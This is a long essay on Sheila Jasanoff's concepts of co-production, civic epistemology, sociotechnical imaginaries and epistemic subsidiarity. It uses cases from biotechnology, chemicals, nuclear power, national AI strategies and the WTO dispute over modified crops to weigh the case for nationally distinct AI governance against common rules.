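# Sheila Jasanoff's civic epistemologies and co-production as an argument for nationally distinct AI governance

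## Co-production and civic epistemology: why the same science leads to different rules

Sheila Jasanoff, a professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, has spent four decades studying cases in which countries read the same evidence about a technology's dangers and reached different answers. She works in science and technology studies (STS), the study of how science, technology and society shape one another. Governments regulating artificial intelligence (AI) can write separate rules, each suited to a country's own institutions, or agree on common rules across borders. The argument for common rules rests partly on the idea that a technology's dangers are much the same everywhere, so countries with the same evidence should reach similar answers. The cases that made Jasanoff's argument known concern chemicals, nuclear power and biotechnology, so they bear on AI only as far as her explanation of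 them applies there too.

Industrial democracies first surprised observers by diverging in how they regulated chemicals. In the 1970s, Jasanoff recalls in *Epistemic Subsidiarity* (2013), most observers expected them to converge on similar limits for pesticides, food additives and industrial compounds. They had similar economies and relied on the same toxicology. A four-country study that Jasanoff published with two colleagues in 1985 found that European governments neither gave carcinogens the priority that Americans did nor built comparable testing programmes, as she reports in *Citizens At Risk* (2002).

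### Co-production

Jasanoff's explanation starts from co-production, the thesis that people make their knowledge of the world and their social order together, with each depending on the other. Jasanoff therefore rejects the familiar sequence in which scientists first establish how dangerous something is and politicians then decide what to do about it. That sequence became official American policy in 1983, when the National Research Council, the advisory arm of the US National Academies, published a report known as the Red Book. The report separated "risk assessment", a purely technical activity, from "risk management", which includes economic and social factors.

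Cancer regulation shows where the sequence breaks down. High-dose animal tests do not show what low doses do to people, so agencies have to rely on assumptions. Jasanoff (2005), in *Judgment Under Siege*, lists the ones American regulators chose in the 1970s: that no exposure is safe, that cancer incidence at high doses extends in a straight line down to low ones, and that humans resemble the most sensitive test animal. Each is both a claim about biology and a decision to err on the side of caution, which the agencies made because new statutes required them to prevent harm before it occurred. Industry called the assumptions unscientific, but an agency that dropped them would have needed others, and it could not have chosen those from the animal data alone. Background studies for the Red Book had found value judgments inside risk assessment, and the report left risk assessment with the separate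 agencies, each with its own legal mission. Jasanoff thinks the report's practice was wiser than its rhetoric, but that the rhetoric had more influence.

This does not make every fact local. A note to *Sheila Jasanoff*, an interview published in French (Jasanoff and Joly, 2019), treats a food's toxicity as knowledge that can hold universally, and a modified crop's effects on the environment and farming practice as knowledge that depends on the place.

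### Civic epistemology

Co-production could operate in the same way everywhere, so Jasanoff needed a second concept, civic epistemology, to explain why countries differ. She introduced it in *Designs on Nature* (2005), a book on the politics of biotechnology in the United States, Britain, Germany and the European Union. A civic epistemology is the institutionalized ways in which a society tests and uses knowledge claims when it makes collective decisions. The book also describes it as the "systematic practices by which a nation's citizens come to know things in common" (quoted in *Cultures of care?*, a study of British animal researchers). In *Civic Epistemologies*, on her website, Jasanoff emphasizes the public's expectation that the state will produce, test and use knowledge in culturally specific ways.

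Officials follow routines that citizens have learnt to recognize as reasonable. When those routines fail in public, people may reject a decision whatever its technical merits. Jasanoff therefore interprets opposition to a risky technology as a breakdown in how a state persuades citizens that it can govern the hazard. She compares countries by how they generate and evaluate policy-relevant knowledge, settle scientific disputes and involve lay people. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) applies the idea to AI, arguing that people are more likely to accept AI rules as legitimate when a government explains them through the forms its own public trusts, such as reasoned decisions, white papers or hearings.

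Civic epistemology is distinct from public opinion. American polls routinely show high confidence in science and scientific experts, yet Jasanoff points out that hardly any major US decision based on technical evidence escapes a challenge, usually in court. She suggests that Americans may trust science as a basis for policy precisely because they can so readily dispute any particular use of it, a connection that a poll measuring trust would miss.

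A civic epistemology is also different from a national appetite for risk, since the same country can accept one new technology and resist another. Around 2001, the United States was growing genetically modified crops on a huge scale while its president restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research. In Britain, the House of Lords voted overwhelmingly to allow the creation of embryos for research, while shoppers refused genetically modified food.

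*Designs on Nature* defines political culture as the systematic means by which a community makes binding collective choices, and civic epistemology is the part of it that deals with knowledge. "National culture" is therefore also too loose a term if it means temperament or custom. Much of a country's civic epistemology is set out in specific laws, such as the American statutes that open government files and advisory committees to the public, or the British law of 1990 that set up a licensing authority for embryo research. Legislators can change these laws, but Jasanoff and Joly's interview describes civic epistemologies as path-dependent, so that earlier choices narrow later ones.

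### Biotechnology in three countries

Suppose a company inserts a gene into maize. A regulator can ask whether the resulting plant is safe to eat and grow, and compare it with ordinary maize. Or the regulator can treat genetic modification itself as the reason for review, and examine every plant made this way, however ordinary it looks. The first approach assesses the product and the second the process. Toxicological evidence cannot settle which approach to use, because the choice determines which questions toxicologists have to answer.

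American policymakers focused on the products of biotechnology. Under the White House's 1986 Coordinated Framework, agencies regulated biotechnology through existing laws, on the ground that the new methods extended older ways of breeding and altering organisms. Jasanoff (2005), in *In the democracies of DNA*, notes that the document had to balance this claim of continuity against its promotion of the same methods as a source of exciting innovation. British regulators focused on the process, which remade living things in ways that neither experts nor the public yet understood well. In Germany the worry was the programme, an alliance of science, industry and the state that might escape legal control. Jasanoff connects this worry with the country's postwar legal order.

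Regulators in the United States and Europe both called modified foods "substantially equivalent" to their conventional counterparts, but they used the finding differently. According to *Regulatory diversity* (2006), Erik Millstone's review of *Designs on Nature*, the finding was enough to satisfy US regulators, while in Europe it came to mark only the start of an assessment.

Jasanoff argues that the pattern seen in crop regulation also holds for human reproduction, which would be unlikely if the national differences were isolated quirks. The rules below are those she described in 2005.

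| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified crops | Existing product laws | Case-by-case approval: one maize accepted, two other crops refused | Statute of 2004 with limits on land, a national register and damages for contaminated neighbours |
| Embryonic stem cells | Federal money only for cell lines that existed by August 2001 | Research on embryos up to about 14 days, under a licensing authority | No creation or destruction of embryos for research; imports of cell lines made before a cut-off date |
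| Surrogacy | State courts decide disputes as they arise | Lawful, but contracts unenforceable and advertising for a surrogate a crime | Prohibited |

American institutions tend to let people try things and resolve grievances in court afterwards. Britain sets a national framework and leaves unclear cases to expert bodies. German legislators try to draw the line in advance, so that entities of uncertain status never come into being. German practice was less tidy than this principle, and in 2004 officials admitted that modified crops were growing in secret on 29 plots.

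### Whose judgment counts

These styles reflect different answers to why anyone should believe an expert. Playing on the word "body", Jasanoff notes that expert advice involves a body of knowledge, the bodies of the individual experts, and the advisory bodies, such as committees, on which they sit. All three bodies matter in every country, but each of the three countries relies mainly on one and neglects the others.

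In the United States, a decision's credibility depends on the knowledge behind it. That knowledge is supposed to be "sound science", free of political influence, and opponents attack a decision by alleging that politics got in. In 2003 the White House budget office proposed a single form of outside peer review for significant regulatory science across the federal agencies. The proposal drew 187 written comments, about two-thirds of them critical. In her comment, Jasanoff urged the office to withdraw the proposal because regulatory science differs from research science and "peer review" cannot simply be moved from one to the other. The revised version cited her work, but only for points that suited the proposal. She interprets the episode as a transfer of control from the agencies to the White House, which the language of scientific quality helped to hide.

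Britain relies more on individual experts, who earn their standing through both knowledge and a record of public service. The state trusts them to discern what the public needs. This arrangement assumes that sensible people will see the same facts in the same way. It failed badly over "mad cow" disease. In 1996 it emerged that government advisers had wrongly predicted that the disease would not pass from cattle to humans, and had kept their uncertainty from the public.

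German practice relies on committees. Legislation often specifies their membership in detail so that they mirror the interests concerned, with each member representing a recognized body of opinion or experience. The reasoning should be *nachvollziehbar*, which Jasanoff translates as "transparently repeatable", meaning that an outsider could retrace the steps. She says American administrative law has no such concept. The drawback of the German approach is that once a committee contains every viewpoint that counts as reasonable, a citizen with a different view has no basis for being heard.

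A report that would settle a matter in one of these countries may therefore carry little authority in another. An American litigant sees an eminent chairman's opinion as a claim without data, and a German official may see a quantitative risk estimate as one party's view.

### Reasoning and strictness

Jasanoff herself raises the hardest question about civic epistemologies: if they are durable, why did Europeans and Americans switch places on risk? In the 1970s Europeans seemed less risk averse than Americans about chemicals, cancer and nuclear power, but by the 1990s they seemed more risk averse about genetically modified organisms.

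Some observers say that American debates about technology began earlier and had matured. Others point to European protectionism, public ignorance or media hype. Jasanoff rejects all these explanations. She replies that European governments often supported imports of modified crops and that the resistance came from the public, which weakens the protectionism explanation. She finds no persuasive evidence that Europeans knew less than Americans, and cites surveys from around 2000 in which most American consumers did not know that modified ingredients were widespread in their staple foods. She offers no separate evidence against media hype, and in her own account of Britain, news reports about possible health hazards helped intensify the public's distrust.

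Americans who do not know that they are eating modified food have not accepted it. Millstone mentions an unpublished US government survey in which about 74% of Americans wanted labels on modified food, and another in which 57% said that a label would make them less likely to buy it. Europe required labels from 1997. Consumers began to avoid the labelled products, retailers stopped stocking them and manufacturers switched ingredients. That one rule could account for much of the difference between what American and European shops sell. This is consistent with Jasanoff's account, since a government that regards modified maize as the same product as ordinary maize has little reason to label it, but labelling is a concrete mechanism that the broad contrast between political cultures leaves out.

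Jasanoff replaces the rival theories with a claim about procedure. The adversarial American process subjected evidence on chemicals to closer scrutiny than Europe's more cooperative systems did, and often produced earlier, "if not stricter", regulation. The same American institutions were lenient on modified crops. One plausible reason is that precautionary statutes gave challengers legal grounds for their challenges in the 1970s, whereas the 1986 framework declared existing law sufficient and created no new duties to enforce. In Britain, the change followed the failure of trusted advisers over mad cow disease. In both countries, the level of protection depended on statutes and events that are not part of a civic epistemology.

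So the concept explains much about how a country will argue over a risk but little about how strict its rules will be. Jasanoff has at times claimed more. In her 2005 comparison, she ranks three countries by their tolerance for "monsters", her word for entities that cross settled boundaries of nature or society. The United States encourages them, Britain permits them and Germany forbids them. That ranking fits biotechnology. It does not fit carcinogens, on which the United States acted first, and it does not fully explain stem cell policy, where Jasanoff attributes President Bush's restrictions to the need to hold an electoral coalition together. She may well be right about Bush, but an account that turns to coalition politics whenever the pattern fails is a weak guide to how countries will regulate the next technology.

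### Nations that disagree with themselves

One objection to describing how "Germany" or "the United States" reasons is that people within a nation disagree. Research on other topics gives this objection some support. *The social and scientific values that shape national climate scenarios*, a comparison of the Netherlands, Switzerland and Britain, finds that civic epistemology strongly influences official climate projections. It also finds disagreements within each country over methods, communication and intended users, which the prevailing relations between science and society often mask. If so, scholars who study official output will tend to see more agreement than there is.

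Jasanoff's own cases show Americans divided. New Jersey's highest court refused to enforce a surrogacy contract, while California's gave the couple who had intended to have the child priority over the woman who bore it. In the 2004 presidential election, two views of science and government competed. Her work suggests that the opponents still shared a way of arguing. Both surrogacy disputes went to court after the fact. Scientists campaigning against the Bush administration demanded the restoration of scientific integrity, and the administration's budget office defended its peer-review plan in the name of objectivity and integrity. On this view, a nation is united by its accepted form of argument. That is less unity than the phrase "national culture" suggests, and Bush's appeal to ethics over science on stem cells is hard to reconcile with even this limited unity.

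In the interview with Joly, Jasanoff objects to the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's universal "we", the single humanity that supposedly shares one experience of modern risk, and asks scholars to attend to plurality and contradiction. The same request could apply to the national generalizations she defends. She nevertheless insists that the nation-state is far from obsolete, because the processes that make public knowledge credible have deep roots in national history and institutions. *Why should we promote public engagement with science?* reports that she elsewhere describes publics as groups that form selectively around particular issues, so one country can have several.

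Another doubt is whether the concept explains national differences in regulation or only describes them. Jasanoff infers a civic epistemology from the way a country regulates, then uses it to account for the way the country regulates. This is circular unless the concept also holds for cases it was not drawn from. She identified the product, process and programme framings in 1995 and judged ten years later that new disputes still fitted them, but she was assessing her own work. The climate study is more independent, and its results are mixed. It found real national differences in what counts as good science for decisions. The Swiss wanted tried and peer-reviewed methods, while the British adopted a new and largely untested way of quantifying uncertainty. But the British choice would have been hard to predict from Jasanoff's portrait of a country that trusts experienced individuals.

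Calestous Juma, a scholar of technology and development, made a related complaint when the book appeared. Juma (2005) argued in *Book Review* that in times of flux the sources of change matter as much as the political setting, and that biotechnology had developed alongside globalization. Jasanoff does write about such forces, including the worldwide push for deregulation after 1989, but she uses comparison for a different purpose. In *Citizens At Risk* she calls it a diagnostic instrument, a way for people inside one system to notice options that their own habits hide. Barbara Prainsack's study of cloning and stem cell research in Israel, which *Cultures of care?* summarizes, goes further towards an explanation. Prainsack argued that neither Jewish moral teaching nor the country's enthusiasm for large families could alone account for Israel's permissive rules. In her account, the two overlapped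 in how ethicists and patients governed their own conduct, until permissiveness became common sense.

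## Sociotechnical imaginaries and the comparison of national AI strategies

In the late 2010s many governments began to publish national AI strategies. These contain few factual claims and many promises about the society that AI will bring, so civic epistemology, a society's way of testing claims, is of limited use for comparing them. Jasanoff has a separate concept for such promises, the sociotechnical imaginary, which is a shared, publicly performed vision of a desirable future that a society hopes to reach through science and technology.

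A South Korean scandal shows that a promised future can keep its appeal after the scientific claims behind it have failed. In 2004 and 2005 the cloning researcher Hwang Woo-Suk reported breakthroughs with human stem cells, and it then emerged that he had fabricated results. One poll found that nearly 70% of South Koreans still wanted to give his team a second chance if it had the "indigenous technology" to produce early embryos by cloning. In *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, a proposal for a research project planned for 2007 to 2009, Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling argue that South Koreans understood the fraud perfectly well but interpreted it through a national aspiration to protect Korean technology against foreign competitors.

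### From nations to firms and movements

Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries in *Containing the Atom* (2009), a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American government presented itself as a responsible regulator that had to contain a potentially runaway technology. South Korea's governments pursued "atoms for development". In 1972 President Park Chung Hee put this wider vision of development into a new constitution, with an article on promoting science and technology for the economy. The contrast also shows in liability law. In 1975 South Korea capped liability for nuclear accidents at 3 billion won, then about $6.2 million. The cap rose to 50 billion won in 2001, still far below the American total of about $10 billion. Jasanoff and Kim argue that the two imaginaries underlay very different responses to the accidents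 at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the anti-nuclear movement.

The 2009 article defined imaginaries as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" reflected in how a country designs and carries out "nation-specific" projects in science and technology. In the introduction to *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), which she edited with Kim, Jasanoff revised the definition to "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions rest on a shared understanding of the kind of society that scientific advances can make possible and that will support further advances.

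The new definition no longer includes the phrase "nation-specific". Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025), in *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 articles that use the concept, interpret the new definition as extending the concept to corporations, social movements and professional societies. The book that contains the new definition includes a chapter on the agrochemical company Syngenta. According to the Harvard STS Program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, there is no single correct unit of analysis, and technology companies such as IBM and Apple have imaginaries of their own.

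Imaginaries are still tied to the nation, though more loosely. In the same 2015 introduction, Jasanoff associates them with the distinctive political and constitutional cultures of sovereign nations. The project proposal explains this emphasis by arguing that many imaginaries compete in any society, but national ones tend to last longer because states control powerful means of shaping identity, such as defence systems, policy instruments and sometimes the media.

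The policy theorist Carol Bacchi (2022), in *Sociotechnical imaginaries and WPR exploring connections*, asks which collective does the imagining. She traces the idea of a single American "political culture" to the 1920s, when it helped smooth over worries about strikes and riots, and she suspects that talk of a national imaginary hides dissent in the same way. Jasanoff accepts that several imaginaries can coexist in a society, but Bacchi replies that tensions within any one of them tend to go unexamined. The origins of a term are a good reason to check whether a country's people share the vision that scholars attribute to it, though they do not show that the term misdescribes people today.

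### Four governments, one story

The best-known comparison of AI strategies that uses the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries is by Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*. They chose China and the United States as claimants to leadership in AI, and France and Germany as the most powerful states in the European Union. For each country, they collected the documents that the government had officially labelled and published as an AI strategy and that contained some policy measures. The resulting 14 documents date from July 2017 to June 2021. They read all of them closely without regard to country, grouped the recurring themes, and worked out how the themes combined into an argument. This interpretive discourse analysis deliberately gives less weight to the funding and regulation that governments announced than to how they argued for them.

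All four governments told much the same story, which began by presenting AI as inevitable. Leaders described AI either as a break with all previous history or as the latest in a line of great achievements, and both versions made it look like something that would arrive by itself. At a White House summit in 2018, the technology adviser Michael Kratsios listed AI alongside American oil and American medicine, which he presented as achievements that had fuelled the world's industries and conquered diseases.

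Leaders then argued that AI was necessary because rivals were pressing ahead and a nation that hesitated would lose prosperity and security. The US Defense Department warned that failure to adopt AI would weaken alliances and lower living standards. German officials wrote that in this phase of digitalization "the fast beat the slow".

Finally, they admitted that the consequences were uncertain, which created a need for leadership. President Emmanuel Macron told his audience they could count on him to build "the true renaissance that Europe needs".

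The ending is hard to reconcile with the beginning, since leaders have little to decide if AI will arrive and transform society whatever they do. Bareis and Katzenbach point out this inconsistency and explain it as politically useful. Presenting AI as inevitable removes the question of whether to adopt it, but treating the outcome as uncertain still leaves politicians to decide how.

The governments differed in what they wanted AI for.

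| | Documents | Vision | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House summit summary, two defence strategy summaries, an executive order, a document on a research task force | Free enterprise keeps the country in the lead and empowers its workers | Kratsios promised to remove barriers to innovation "wherever and whenever we can" |
| Germany | AI strategy, high-tech strategy, comments on an EU white paper | "AI made in Germany": industrial uses guided by ethical and constitutional values | AI should promote freedom of action and self-determination for every citizen |
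| France | The Villani report, a speech by Macron, a website | The state steers AI towards human flourishing | Priorities include early detection of disease, areas short of doctors and zero-emission transport |
| China | National development plan, three-year industry plan, white paper on standards | AI strengthens social order and government | AI should detect "group cognition and psychological changes" in good time |

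Bareis and Katzenbach argue that governments help to bring these futures about. Ministries fund research, set principles and write rules, and projects and organizations then form around the vision. Leaders who have made bold promises also come under pressure to keep them. The longer this continues, the harder it is to change course, and a country may become locked in. This would be co-production, since a vision of society would shape the technology that later sustains it. But the mechanism comes from earlier research on technological expectations, and Bareis and Katzenbach did not follow any AI programme for long enough to see whether it operated. They expect resistance, and say that the fall of a government, among other things, could interrupt the process.

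### What the comparison can support

Both sides of the argument about common rules can use these findings. Those who favour national rules can point out that four governments wanted different things from the same technology, even though they gave nearly the same account of its importance. Anyone writing a common rule on automated monitoring would have to choose between a Chinese plan that makes monitoring an aim and a French president who warned against technology as "a form of control authority".

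Those who favour common rules can reply that the governments described their problem in almost identical terms, including a fear of falling behind. If each government hesitates to restrain its own companies because other countries might not follow, a common rule could help all of them. Countries with different visions can also share a law. France and Germany have both been under the EU's AI Act since 2024, although their visions were fairly close to begin with.

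The study leaves open whether political culture produced the differences. Bareis and Katzenbach attribute them to culture, politics and economics together, and the economic explanation is sometimes enough. A country with a large manufacturing sector, for example, has an obvious reason to want AI in its factories. The documents also differ in kind, and a president speaking at the Collège de France, an eminent research institution, is likely to sound more philosophical than officials addressing an industry summit. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that the choice of format also reflects national institutions. That is plausible, but it makes it hard to tell how much of a document reflects a country's vision of AI and how much reflects the occasion.

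Jasanoff and her colleagues do not claim to isolate causes in this way. The Harvard STS Program's *Methodological Pointers* explain that interpretive comparison does not necessarily look for causal connections that hold across cases. In a 2013 passage that Bacchi quotes, Jasanoff and Kim wrote that imaginaries are "never strictly determinative of policy outcomes".

The project proposal provides a somewhat better test because it listed in advance the political and social risks expected to preoccupy each country: over-regulation and terrorism in the United States, falling behind in South Korea, and "lawless innovation" in Germany. About a decade later, the Trump administration was promising to remove barriers to AI, and German officials were tying it to constitutional values. The expectations for the United States and Germany held up well for a technology the project had not planned to study,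 which partly answers the charge that Jasanoff's national portraits are circular. The fear of falling behind distinguishes South Korea less well, since it appears in all four AI strategies in Bareis and Katzenbach's sample.

Citizens may not share these visions. The *Methodological Pointers* warn that official texts tend to favour the imaginations of elites, and recommend combining them with other evidence, such as interviews, images, protests and public controversies. Bareis and Katzenbach used only official texts, so they found the visions of four governments. Calling these visions national assumes that the public agrees with them.

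Public agreement also would not settle whether the rules should differ between countries. China's plan to detect psychological changes in groups of citizens is the most distinctive item in the sample. Someone who objects to it on grounds of individual rights has no reason to stop objecting because the plan reflects a national vision. Defending separate rules requires a further argument about which differences deserve respect.

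### Disagreement within countries

Interviews give a less orderly picture than official strategies. In *Negotiating the future of AI*, Richter (2026) reports a study with Christian Katzenbach and Jing Zeng, first published in 2025. They interviewed 40 people who work on AI or take part in debates about it (18 in the United States, 12 in Germany and 10 in China) and identified three leading imaginaries in each country. They conclude that national perceptions of AI are not monolithic.

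In Germany, one group of government bodies, industry associations and non-governmental organizations wanted the country to compete through well-regulated innovation and so preserve its digital sovereignty. A second group of companies, allied advocacy groups and unions put more hope in international cooperation and criticized European regulation as too general. A third group, led by academics, regarded AI as a tool that people must control and wanted less talk of both utopia and catastrophe.

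In the United States, academics, NGOs, journalists and some industry researchers held much the same view of AI as a tool, which they contrasted with the government's ambition for global dominance. On this question, American academics may well have more in common with German academics than with their own government. In China, confidence that AI could ease inequality, crime and the problems of an ageing population coexisted with a picture of the country as a "stumbling AI superpower". Interviewees worried about the supply of advanced chips and investors' impatience for quick returns, and some cited Europe's data protection law as a model.

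The sample limits what one can conclude. Richter's table of interviewees has no column for government in any country, so the accounts of what governments want come largely from people outside them. Seven of the ten Chinese interviewees were academics, and the researchers interviewed no journalists or NGO staff there. They also found participants partly through referrals, which tends to bring in people who know one another. Forty interviews of this kind can show that people disagree, but not how many hold each view.

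Katzenbach worked on both studies, and their results are compatible. A strategy sets out the vision that a government has adopted, while the interviews reveal some of the competing visions. Nationality still matters in the interviews because the relative influence of these visions differs by country. Industry has the most influence over the American debate and the state over the Chinese one, while Germans argue about AI largely as a question about Europe. Jasanoff's biotechnology cases similarly show limited unity among Americans.

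The American interviews also reveal a corporate imaginary in which AI is the key technology of the future and Silicon Valley companies are central to regulating it. Companies promote this vision as socially beneficial, although Richter considers it economic at its core. Interviewees said that people inside the companies talk more modestly about what particular models do. American companies lobby their government for the vision of national dominance, whereas German and Chinese companies have taken up visions that their governments led.

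Corporate imaginaries make it harder to read national rules as expressions of national values. A company that sells the same model in many countries has reasons to promote the same future in all of them, and a rule that a government defends as true to the national character may owe much to that company's lobbying. Companies can influence international rules too, so this does not favour common rules over national ones, but anyone assessing a government's account of its national vision needs to check who proposed that vision.

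### A change of president

The Harvard STS Program's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* distinguishes imaginaries from policy agendas, which are more explicit, issue-specific and goal-directed. By that description, a national AI strategy closely resembles an agenda. One way to tell whether it also expresses an imaginary is to see which parts of it survive a change of government.

South Korea's vision of technology as a means of national development seems to have survived the country's transition to democracy in the late 1980s, attacks by citizens' groups on the old policy of growth before distribution, and controversy over nuclear power. Jasanoff and colleagues judged in their proposal that its underlying logic was essentially unchanged.

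American AI policy has been less steady. Bareis and Katzenbach read five US documents, four from Donald Trump's first presidency and one from the early months of Joe Biden's. They included none from the Obama administration, although their period begins in 2016, and they observe that Trump's officials took a substantially different stance from Obama's. They found continuity between the Trump and Biden administrations, which shared a nationalist appeal to technological leadership.

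Later events only partly support this. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI systems to report the results of safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and within days issued another on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Both presidents wanted the United States to lead in AI, but they disagreed about how closely the government should supervise the companies developing it.

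The determination to stay ahead has lasted in the American vision, but it has close counterparts in the other three countries' strategies. In 2018, the most distinctively American part of the vision seemed to be its preference for leaving companies alone. That preference matters most for regulation, and it changed with the presidency, so a diplomat who had treated it as a fixed national trait would have misjudged American policy in 2023.

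The reversal also suggests that lock-in depends on a commitment's form. Biden's reporting requirement rested on an executive order, which the next president could revoke without Congress. Park wrote South Korea's vision into a constitution, and later governments built reactors that would have been far harder to undo.

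## Epistemic subsidiarity: the argument for protecting national ways of reasoning

In her 2013 article *Epistemic Subsidiarity*, Jasanoff argues that national ways of reasoning about risk deserve protection. Subsidiarity is the constitutional principle that political decisions belong at the lowest level of government that can feasibly make them, so that central authorities do not override deeply held local commitments. It usually protects a community's decisions on matters such as religion or family life. Jasanoff extends it to the community's methods for reaching decisions, including how it establishes the facts about a risk.

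### From difference to protection

The argument has four premises:

1. Regulatory standards combine facts with political choices.
2. Nations differ systematically in how they combine the two.
3. These national arrangements are settled political commitments, which merit respect for much the same reasons as a country's federal structure or voting rules.
4. Harmonization, the removal of differences between national standards, overrides these commitments without good grounds when its advocates treat risk assessment as a matter of science alone.

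Jasanoff concludes that international regimes should protect "legitimate local and national preferences for institutionalized modes of public reasoning". Public reasoning is her term for how a state produces, evaluates and justifies the knowledge behind its decisions before its citizens.

Jasanoff's comparisons of how countries regulate chemicals and biotechnology support the first two premises. She moves from describing countries to making a demand on outsiders by comparing rules about expert evidence with voting rules. She reasons that modern governments take many decisions that are too technical for most citizens to check, so each country has had to work out whom to trust and on what terms. A rule about expert evidence helps to justify a technical decision to the people who must live with it, much as a voting rule helps to justify a government.

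The premise about harmonization matters because science has unusual authority in liberal democracies. It can override even strong religious or personal convictions. For example, American public schools may not teach creationism, and governments may require schoolchildren to be vaccinated. If risk assessment were purely scientific, a common method could have the same authority over a country that preferred its own. Jasanoff denies that a common method has this authority, because risk assessment also involves political choices.

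Rules on participation show what protecting a national way of reasoning would involve. American regulatory statutes often give rights to "interested and affected parties", meaning people with a personal and often economic stake. Elsewhere the right to take part may come from membership of a trade union, business organization or professional society. An international procedure that invited comments from all stakeholders would seem neutral to Americans, but it would replace participation based on membership, even if every country could still set its own limits on a hazard.

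The article supports a modest and an ambitious version of the conclusion. The modest version is that anyone who wants to replace a national process must give good grounds. The ambitious version is that a people's preferred style of reasoning deserves the same kind of protection as its constitutional choices. The modest version is much easier to defend because it only settles who has to justify the change. Both versions are compatible with common standards. Jasanoff calls harmonization an essential instrument of international risk governance, and adds that it requires political as well as technical cooperation.

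### Coexistence, cosmopolitanism and constitutionalism

Jasanoff describes three models of epistemic subsidiarity, which differ in how much countries owe one another. The least demanding is coexistence, in which separate regimes operate side by side and each country must only keep its choices from spoiling those of others. The European Union adopted this policy so that farmers and consumers could choose between genetically modified and unmodified crops. Member states could not set their own levels of acceptable risk for an authorized crop, but they could decide how to balance the two kinds of farming. Britain had tended to consult only pre-selected members of the public, but in 2003 it held a nationwide consultation. Germany relied on legislation and clear standards. Austria insisted on deciding for itself which technologies were acceptable, and kept some out of the country.

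Bees cross these boundaries, gathering pollen from modified and unmodified plants alike, so organic honey producers cannot guarantee what their bees have fed on. Jasanoff takes the example from Javier Lezaun, who studied how European beekeepers became a political group that questioned whether coexistence was possible at all. She concedes that the model needs a degree of containment that nobody can achieve without occasional leaks.

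Under cosmopolitanism, each country also tries to understand the reasons behind other countries' decisions, and respects those decisions unless they endanger its own legitimate aims. Jasanoff thinks that unequal power prevents this, and her example is the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The American company's process required storing large amounts of an extremely dangerous chemical, methyl isocyanate. Americans had tolerated such storage in a fairly sparsely populated valley in West Virginia, but Bhopal was a dense city in a country with no experience of handling chemical risks on that scale. Jasanoff argues that technical standards rest on assumptions about how a society will handle accidents and compensate the injured, and that those assumptions did not hold in India.

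The victims' lawyers sued in the United States, where damages were likely to be higher, and argued that the Indian legal system was not mature enough for such a large case. A federal judge rejected the argument and sent the case back to India. Indian lawyers developed new theories of liability, including one that would have made the whole enterprise liable, but these had no influence on American law, even though the technology had moved easily from the United States to India.

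Bhopal also complicates the case for protecting national institutions. The victims' lawyers wanted to avoid India's courts, but the American judge ruled that the case belonged there. A rule of simply respecting national arrangements would have produced the same result. Jasanoff objects that an American judge had the power to decide where the case belonged and whose rules applied.

Constitutionalism places national differences within overarching norms that set out each jurisdiction's duties. Jasanoff considers it the most demanding model because many of the principles have never been written down. Science enables and limits what governments do, much as a constitution does, but scholars have to infer the terms on which it does so from sources such as *Daubert*, the 1993 decision in which the US Supreme Court set a new rule for admitting scientific evidence. Those terms also differ between countries,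 as American, British and German expert advice illustrates.

Jasanoff concedes that constitutionalism will remain elusive while national regulators give so little thought to science's place in their own systems. Another difficulty is that *Daubert* and her other examples concern law within a single country. She calls the source and content of the shared norms the model's central problem, but does not say what the norms would be or who would write them.

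### The trade dispute over modified crops

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina began a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) against the European Communities, the EU's official name there. They complained that Europe had stopped approving genetically modified crops, and that several member states were banning products the EU had already approved. They did not attack European regulation as such. *GMO Trade Wars* (Peel 2005) points out that Canada argued there would be no problem if Europe followed its own approval procedures.

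The central law was the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, known as the SPS Agreement. It lets countries choose their own level of protection, but they must base their measures on a risk assessment and support them with sufficient scientific evidence, even if they treat foreign and domestic goods alike. In Jasanoff's terms, the agreement leaves countries free on the "what" but constrains them on the "how". Article 5.7 makes an exception for temporary measures when the evidence is insufficient.

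Jasanoff and four other scholars sent the panel hearing the case an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a dispute. *Amicus Curiae Brief* (Busch, Grove-White and colleagues, 2004) is dated 30 April 2004 and responds to an American submission made nine days earlier. Jasanoff's 2013 article dates the brief to 2003, the year the dispute began.

The scholars argued that risk assessment is neither a single method nor a science, and that what counts as an adequate assessment depends on the degree of certainty and consensus. Certainty is how far scientists can rely on existing knowledge, and consensus is how far people agree on the questions to ask, the methods to use and the values to protect. *Adjudicating the GM Food Wars* (Winickoff, Jasanoff and colleagues, 2005), the journal version of the brief, gives smoking as an example that is high on both. Studies in many countries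 agree that smoking can cause cancer and heart disease, so the evidence can settle most of the matter.

The brief placed modified crops low on both variables. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, had taken seven years to agree on how to assess modified foods. American regulators were still learning too. They had approved StarLink maize as food for animals but not for people, and in 2000 its DNA turned up in processed food. After a large recall, the government stopped issuing split approvals.

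The Codex evidence supports both sides. Seven years of argument suggest low consensus, but the commission reached agreement in July 2003, the month before the WTO established the panel. Winickoff and colleagues themselves treat the existence of an international standard as a crucial indicator of consensus.

Busch and colleagues asked the panel to act like an administrative tribunal and check whether Europe had considered the evidence, asked the relevant questions and given reasons, without deciding whether its risk assessment was scientifically correct. They also asked the panel to accept public deliberation as part of risk assessment, and to find that the alleged moratorium was not an "undue delay". They still considered harmonization around common standards "a worthy goal".

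The journal version limited this freedom. A country using the Article 5.7 exception would have to present a plan of studies with expected completion dates, and the panel would check its progress. As certainty and consensus about a risk grew, the range of acceptable measures would narrow. When both were high, the exception would normally be unavailable.

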